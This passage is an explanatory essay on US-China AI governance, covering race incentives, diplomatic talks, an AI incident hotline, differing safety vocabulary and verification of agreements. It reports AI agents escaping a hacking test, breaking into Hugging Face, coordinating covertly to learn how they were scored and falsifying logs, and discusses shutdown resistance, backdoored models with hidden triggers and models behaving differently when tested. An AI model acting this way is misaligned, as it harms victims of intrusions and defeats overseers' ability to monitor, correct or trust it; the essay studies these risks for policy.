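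The race game can include this argument through e, which is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster. A team's e falls when it comes to fear disaster more. If each government thinks loss of control is twice as bad as the other's victory, e is 0.5, and with two teams and μ = 1, both choose complete safety. This doesn't require them to like or trust each other any more than before.

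Chinese officials talk about loss of control, but the minister of state security did not list it separately among the risks of AI. A state can care about controlling what people read and still pay little attention to whether an AI agent resists being shut down.

A state that values control may also be bad at learning about dangers. Soviet nuclear officials knew before 1986 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, but they didn't properly warn its operators. An engineer in Hangzhou who finds that a new model disables its shutdown software might likewise hesitate to report this if the government has made the model a national priority.

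American officials could make the same mistake for different reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A risk of that size may be too small to stop a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game whose simplest version has two developers, each either always safe or always unsafe. With that game's payoffs, both developers choose to be unsafe if the chance that unsafe development ends in ruin is below about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, they can end up either both safe or both unsafe, depending on what each expects of the other. Safety is the only stable outcome above 92%.

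In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the idea that each country does better by racing, no matter what the other does. They argue that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. The second point matters most if the Chinese government is already inclined to be careful, because an American decision to race could then create the reckless competitor that Americans feared.

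No published Chinese rule requires developers to test whether a model resists shutdown, so a Chinese leader's fear of losing control of AI currently has little legal effect on companies' work. If Beijing made such tests compulsory, American officials would have better evidence of Chinese caution than they can get from speeches.

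## What can states agree on if their models serve different ends?

Governments can agree to reduce shared dangers even if one wants chatbots that uphold core socialist values and another wants chatbots without "woke" opinions. For example, neither wants a rival's AI agents to break into a power station by accident. The United States and China have looked for such agreements since 2023. They have agreed to talk, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. By one account, they have also agreed to keep people in charge of other major military actions. Neither country has promised to build less AI, and there are no inspections.

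### The record since 2023

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised to cooperate, but set no limits. Later that month, Xi Jinping met President Biden in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI.

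The first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, failed. Four people who attended told the paper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

Biden and Xi did agree in Peru that November on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). This wording is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country could still use AI to search radar data for incoming missiles, as long as a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

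Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials discussed reviving the emergency channel. Fudan University (2026) argued afterwards that the visit had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic, but the two presidents didn't agree on a channel until September.

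That month, the two governments held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Chip controls, which had derailed the Geneva talks, were not on the agenda, according to the Chinese business website 虎嗅's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026).

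### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". (The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".) He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

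The Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) relays from Xinhua, is broader and vaguer, and doesn't mention weapons. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement.

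The accounts don't contradict each other, but only one side has publicly described a rule about military decisions. The first half of that rule covers any military decision, while the second covers only major actions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. A missile strike on an airbase is presumably major, but it is less clear whether the rule would cover a drone that picks out and attacks a single truck.

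The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow lethal autonomous warfare is consistent with the understanding only if a person who launches an operation may let a machine choose individual targets.

Human involvement also protects less than it seems to. According to 虎嗅, citing a CNN story with four sources, American special operations analysts used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrote that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it didn't know about the matter. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry has paid more attention to imaginary disasters than to this one.

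If CNN's account is right, people were involved in every decision, and several of them believed the chatbot. A useful rule would also require someone to check the evidence for an AI system's claim before acting on it.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

The White House had said the next exchange in the AI dialogue would take place by November. A Chinese official involved in the talks said in 玉渊谭天's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), a commentary from China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September. Both sides had mostly stated their positions and planned to work on specific issues in November.

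In a speech on 10 November describing the American agenda, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list that subject. The day before the Shenzhen gathering began, the governments had still not announced a date for a separate session.

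No announcement of a detailed session on AI had appeared by 28 November. By contrast, Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced those talks the day after they ended. Officials may have met about AI without saying so, or counted the conversation between Trump and Xi as the promised exchange, but it seems more likely that the detailed session was delayed. The presidents next meet in Miami in mid-December.

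### Talks with everyone else

China also wants a larger forum. When a reporter asked in September whether a dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI globally, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts who review evidence about AI. Neither can bind a government, and neither covers military uses of AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

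China has meanwhile been building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish it on 6 November. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in 2025, largely to help developing countries share in the technology. Asia Times (2026) reports that 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China at a Shanghai conference in July.

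The organisation could spread Chinese technical standards, including those for testing model outputs. It is less suited to limiting the most dangerous models, because most of their developers are American and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". An agreement on frontier models would therefore have to start with the United States and China, whose companies build most of them.

### An incident channel with no definition of an incident

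The most concrete promise is the channel for the two governments to warn each other about an AI incident. Neither has said publicly what counts as an incident, who would answer a message, or what the other side should do next.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test case for what states can agree on. Hugging Face is an American platform where developers, including Chinese ones, publish models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and from 11 to 13 July the agents broke out of the test and into the platform. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them. VOA reports that they also tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

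Experts have suggested several triggers for the channel, and they give different answers in this case:

| Possible trigger | Would the July attack have counted? |
|---|---|
| An agent gets unauthorised access to internet resources in either country | Yes |
| An incident causes serious physical or economic harm | Probably not |
| An AI system behaves unexpectedly during research | Yes |
| The sending government sees a serious threat to national security | Washington would decide |

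The first trigger comes from Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy. The second comes from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that the two governments haven't settled who decides whether a threat is serious.

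A broad trigger could produce more messages than anyone would read. Huxiu (虎嗅) cites a British group's count of 306 incidents of AI escaping control in July, or about ten a day. Most were presumably minor. A narrow trigger would produce fewer messages but might miss the early signs of something worse.

The timing is a bigger problem. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had instead broken into ModelScope, a similar platform run by Alibaba, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders on American servers for a week, and the US government couldn't have explained them because OpenAI didn't yet know. In a more serious case, such as an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, each government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked,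 according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings. Beijing would need to be able to ask whether certain servers belonged to an American company and get someone to switch them off. The American official who took the message would need a way to reach OpenAI's engineers at night. Treasury and trade officials have led the talks so far, and few of them could do this. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff.

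He also points out that each government must first make its own companies report incidents. China already does this for serious cybersecurity incidents, but the United States has no general federal requirement. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia, an American ally, about the agent in the country's Medicare portal. China could hardly expect to hear sooner unless American law required it.

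### What hotlines have achieved

The idea of a hotline comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow took hours. The Soviet ambassador relied partly on a telegraph messenger, according to a 2024 Lawfare article in favor of an AI hotline. The two governments set up a direct link in 1963.

The United States and China have had less success with hotlines. They announced a secure link between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on a telephone line between their defence ministries in 2008, according to War on the Rocks. But after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Call Me Maybe*, a short study of hotlines on the Effective Altruism Forum, found little evidence that they work and noted that the most important pairs of rivals already have them.

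Chinese leaders may refuse to pick up the phone to show anger, or because they worry that a reliable hotline encourages American forces to take more risks near China. They have more reason to answer a call about an AI incident than one about a balloon, because ignoring a warning about runaway agents in Shanghai's hospitals could mean losing the chance to stop them. Technical staff who speak every month about minor incidents would also be more likely to answer during a major one.

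### One word for safety and security

Defining an incident is difficult partly because of language. English speakers usually say "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies, while Chinese speakers use *anquan* for both. 玉渊谭天 quotes Zhu Yan, a Chinese researcher who has worked with Western AI safety groups, as calling this a basic problem between the two sides.

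*Anquan* also covers political security, which came first in the state security minister's list of AI risks. Suppose an American chatbot helps a student organise a petition in Shanghai. A Chinese official could call this an *anquan* incident and ask Washington to stop it, while an American official would probably call it free speech. If the English text of an agreement covered "AI safety incidents" and the Chinese text covered AI *anquan* incidents, both governments could sign in good faith and then accuse each other of breaking it.

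The American wording is no clearer. The White House says the two leaders chose the term "super intelligence" for the technologies their arrangement covers, while the Chinese statement uses the ordinary term for AI. If a chatbot made another mistake about a Chinese ship, an American official could say the channel doesn't apply because a chatbot isn't super intelligence.

The two countries also sort risks differently. China's standards committee sorts them into three groups: risks built into the technology, risks from using it, and wider effects of its use. A list from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has seven groups, including discrimination, privacy and misuse. According to 玉渊谭天, Americans tend to ask about catastrophes, while Chinese officials tend to ask about specific harms from products in use.

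The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries agree on a shared vocabulary for risks without agreeing on industrial policy. Each would keep its own subsidies, export rules and plans for its companies, but both would mean the same thing by a phrase such as "loss of control".

Defining an incident is a sensible place to begin because the definition can rest on facts that both sides can observe. An incident could mean, for example, that an AI system entered a computer in the other country without the owner's permission, and that the system's operator couldn't stop it within an hour. Applying that definition doesn't require deciding whether the system had good values. The definition also excludes the student's petition, which involves no break-in.

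But definitions of risks can't always be kept separate from industrial policy. If both governments agreed that a model helping someone make a virus was a severe risk, American negotiators would soon ask about Chinese open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Chinese companies win users abroad by publishing weights, so the agreed definition would put pressure on the industrial policy that CICIR wants to leave alone.

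### Promises from a state that can command its companies

China's power over its companies makes its promises easier to carry out. If Xi agreed that no Chinese developer would train a model above a certain size, regulators could order the few companies able to train one not to, and none could safely refuse. Trump would have a harder time enforcing such a limit, because the accord American developers signed in September is voluntary. A binding limit would probably need a vote in Congress, and a company could challenge the limit in court.

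A government that can order a developer to stop can also order it to continue in secret, which makes cheating on an agreement easier. Chinese law also obliges people to keep intelligence work confidential. American agencies run secret programmes too, but an American engineer who reports a violation to a journalist, a member of Congress or a judge has a better chance of being heard than a Chinese engineer would.

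State control can also make real accidents look deliberate. If an agent built on a Chinese model broke into an American bank, officials in Washington might doubt that it was an accident, because Chinese companies must assist the intelligence services. Beijing couldn't easily blame a careless company that everyone believes it controls. Chinese officials could have similar doubts about an American company that had accepted "all lawful uses" of its models.

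The Soviet Union's record on biological weapons offers a precedent for each side of this argument. In 1975 it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. By then it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made vaccines and secretly worked on weapons. The Soviet weapons programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

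Two years before that defection, the same government had signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the United States. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, where a banned missile could have left inside a permitted missile's container. They could measure containers and scan them with an imaging machine. Soviet inspectors did similar work in Utah.

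The Soviet state had as much power over its missile factories as over its biologists, so state control can't explain why it kept to the INF Treaty but broke the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention had no inspections, and a laboratory that grows anthrax for vaccines looks much like one that grows it for weapons. The INF Treaty covered large objects that inspectors could count. The treaty's later history supports the view that inspection made the difference. Inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of developing a banned missile after they ended.

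The precedents don't fit AI perfectly, because a model's weights, unlike a missile, can be copied to another continent within hours. But they suggest that negotiators should ask which parts of AI resemble missiles and which resemble anthrax.

### What an inspector could count

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Chips are the easiest part of AI to verify. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, the chips have serial numbers, and the large data centres that house them need power lines and cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

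The number of chips also limits how much training a developer can do. The total number of operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed, the share of that speed the run uses, and the running time. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training might use 40% of that, so one chip performs roughly 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law, would therefore take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Including cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes, which would be hard to hide from a country with good satellites.

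Smaller runs are much easier to hide. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months. That many chips fit in one ordinary building, and V3 was among the best open-weight models of its time. A limit on training would mainly catch the largest runs, and it would become less effective each year as developers learned to train better models with fewer operations.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat a small part of it to check whether the fingerprints match. They could do this in a secure room on the developer's premises, so the weights would never leave. The method would need changes to chips or their software, and nobody has used it to enforce an agreement between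 governments.

Incidents are partly verifiable because many have a victim. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, and it didn't have to rely on OpenAI's honesty to know that somebody had broken in. If a government says an incident was an accident and that it has switched the agents off, the victim can see whether the attack stops. An accident inside a laboratory has no outside victim, so a government could conceal it much more easily.

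A model's values are the hardest to verify. An inspector could ask the model thousands of questions, but it might detect the test and behave differently elsewhere. A developer could also submit one version and deploy another, or retrain the approved version the next day. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can have a hidden trigger. They trained one to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour.

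Researchers can look inside a model, as they did when they found the feature for the Party's positions in Qwen. But a government is unlikely to give a rival the weights of its best model, and nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights with confidence. So Washington couldn't check a promise from Beijing that Chinese models would never secretly favour China.

| Subject | What an outsider can check | How a government could cheat |
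|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, serial numbers, data centres | Smuggling or secret production |
| Large training runs | Electricity use, chip records, repeating part of a run | Splitting the run or training a smaller model |
| Incidents | The victim's records, whether the attack stops | Denying it, or calling an attack an accident |
| A model's values | Answers to tests, patterns in the weights | Showing another copy, retraining, hidden triggers |

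### Which agreements need shared values?

American and Chinese officials can agree about chips even if they disagree about democracy. The possible agreements differ in how much the two governments must have in common and in how well each can check that the other is complying.

| Agreement | Shared political values needed? | What the governments must settle | Can each check the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
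| Incident notice | No | What counts as an incident | Partly |
| Human control of weapons | Very few | Which actions count as major | Hardly |
| Joint tests | Very few | Methods and danger levels | Partly |
| Limits on training | No | The limit, and who loses most from it | Fairly well for the largest runs |
| What models should value | Yes | Almost everything | No |

An agreement to notify other states of AI incidents requires the least trust, because each side benefits from an honest warning even if it distrusts the sender. States would also lose little if the agreement failed.

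**Human control of weapons** appeals to both governments because neither a president nor the Central Military Commission wants weapons that start a war on their own. But no one can tell by looking at a drone whether a person or a program chooses its target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He also warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

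The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes narrower proposals by American and Chinese experts, including human control of consequential cyberattacks and a ban on targeting nuclear systems. A promise to keep AI-driven attacks away from nuclear command networks would be somewhat easier to check than a general promise, because the side under attack might detect a violation.

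**Joint tests** could begin with each country running the same test on its own models and comparing methods. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices is close to this. The governments wouldn't have to reveal weights, and a test of whether a model resists shutdown has no political content. Tests for biological weapons or hacking are riskier to share, because good questions can show somebody what to try. American and British institutes were able to test Kimi K3 because anyone can download its weights, but Chinese institutes can't examine the best American models in the same way.

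Both governments also want to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has named the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as a possible subject for the dialogue. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua University scholar who takes part in unofficial talks with Americans, told 玉渊谭天 that preventing misuse is in China's interest. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1968 to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even while their own missiles pointed at each other. But an agreement on AI misuse would eventually have to cover open weights, on which the two countries' interests diverge.

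**Limits on training** are also possible without shared values, but both governments would have to believe that larger models are dangerous enough to justify giving something up. A limit set today would also preserve the American lead, so Chinese officials would have reason to suspect the trap that Sullivan described. In the race game, a rule for one team worked much better when the other team could see it. Inspections of chips and large training runs could let each government see whether the other was following the limit, but they would be far more intrusive than anything either has accepted for AI.

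An agreement on what models should value would require China to give up its content rules or the United States to accept them. Neither is likely, but states can reduce severe risks without such an agreement. Whether a model praises or criticises the Communist Party does not determine how well it is protected against misuse.

### The case for expecting little

Some American officials and experts think these talks are a mistake. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claims. The Los Angeles Times connects his warning to a history of Beijing saying it is behind and then winning concessions. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cybersecurity talks, which many in Washington now regret.

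Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May that American policymakers barely supported formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw a race that only one side could win. The administration has since started a dialogue, so that judgement is partly out of date. Trump said after Shenzhen that both he and Xi want AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But Trump rejects international regulation, and chip controls tightened the week of the summit.

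Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit. Chan expects no grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

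A sceptic could add that even a warning channel can do harm. A government could launch an attack, call it an accident and use the channel to delay a response. Officials might also point to the dialogue as proof that they are managing the risk, even if no laboratory has changed its practices.

These objections are strongest against limits on training. An unverified limit would hurt the more honest side, and the Soviet biological programme shows how long a determined state can hide a violation. Americans and Chinese officials both have good reason to reject any limit that depends on trust.

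These objections are much weaker against incident notice. Washington can tell Beijing that an agent has escaped without giving up any chips or training runs. A state that falsely calls an attack an accident still admits where the attack came from, and the victim can keep defending itself while it waits for the agents to stop. McGuire himself says that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. *War on the Rocks* compares the September agreements to Cold War measures that reduced misunderstandings without limiting weapons.

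Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty with it four years later. The two governments still wanted different things from their missiles, but they agreed on which ones to destroy and allowed inspectors to check. American and Chinese negotiators could start with a shorter agreement that defines an AI incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, and lists the telephone numbers of engineers who can switch off the AI agents involved.
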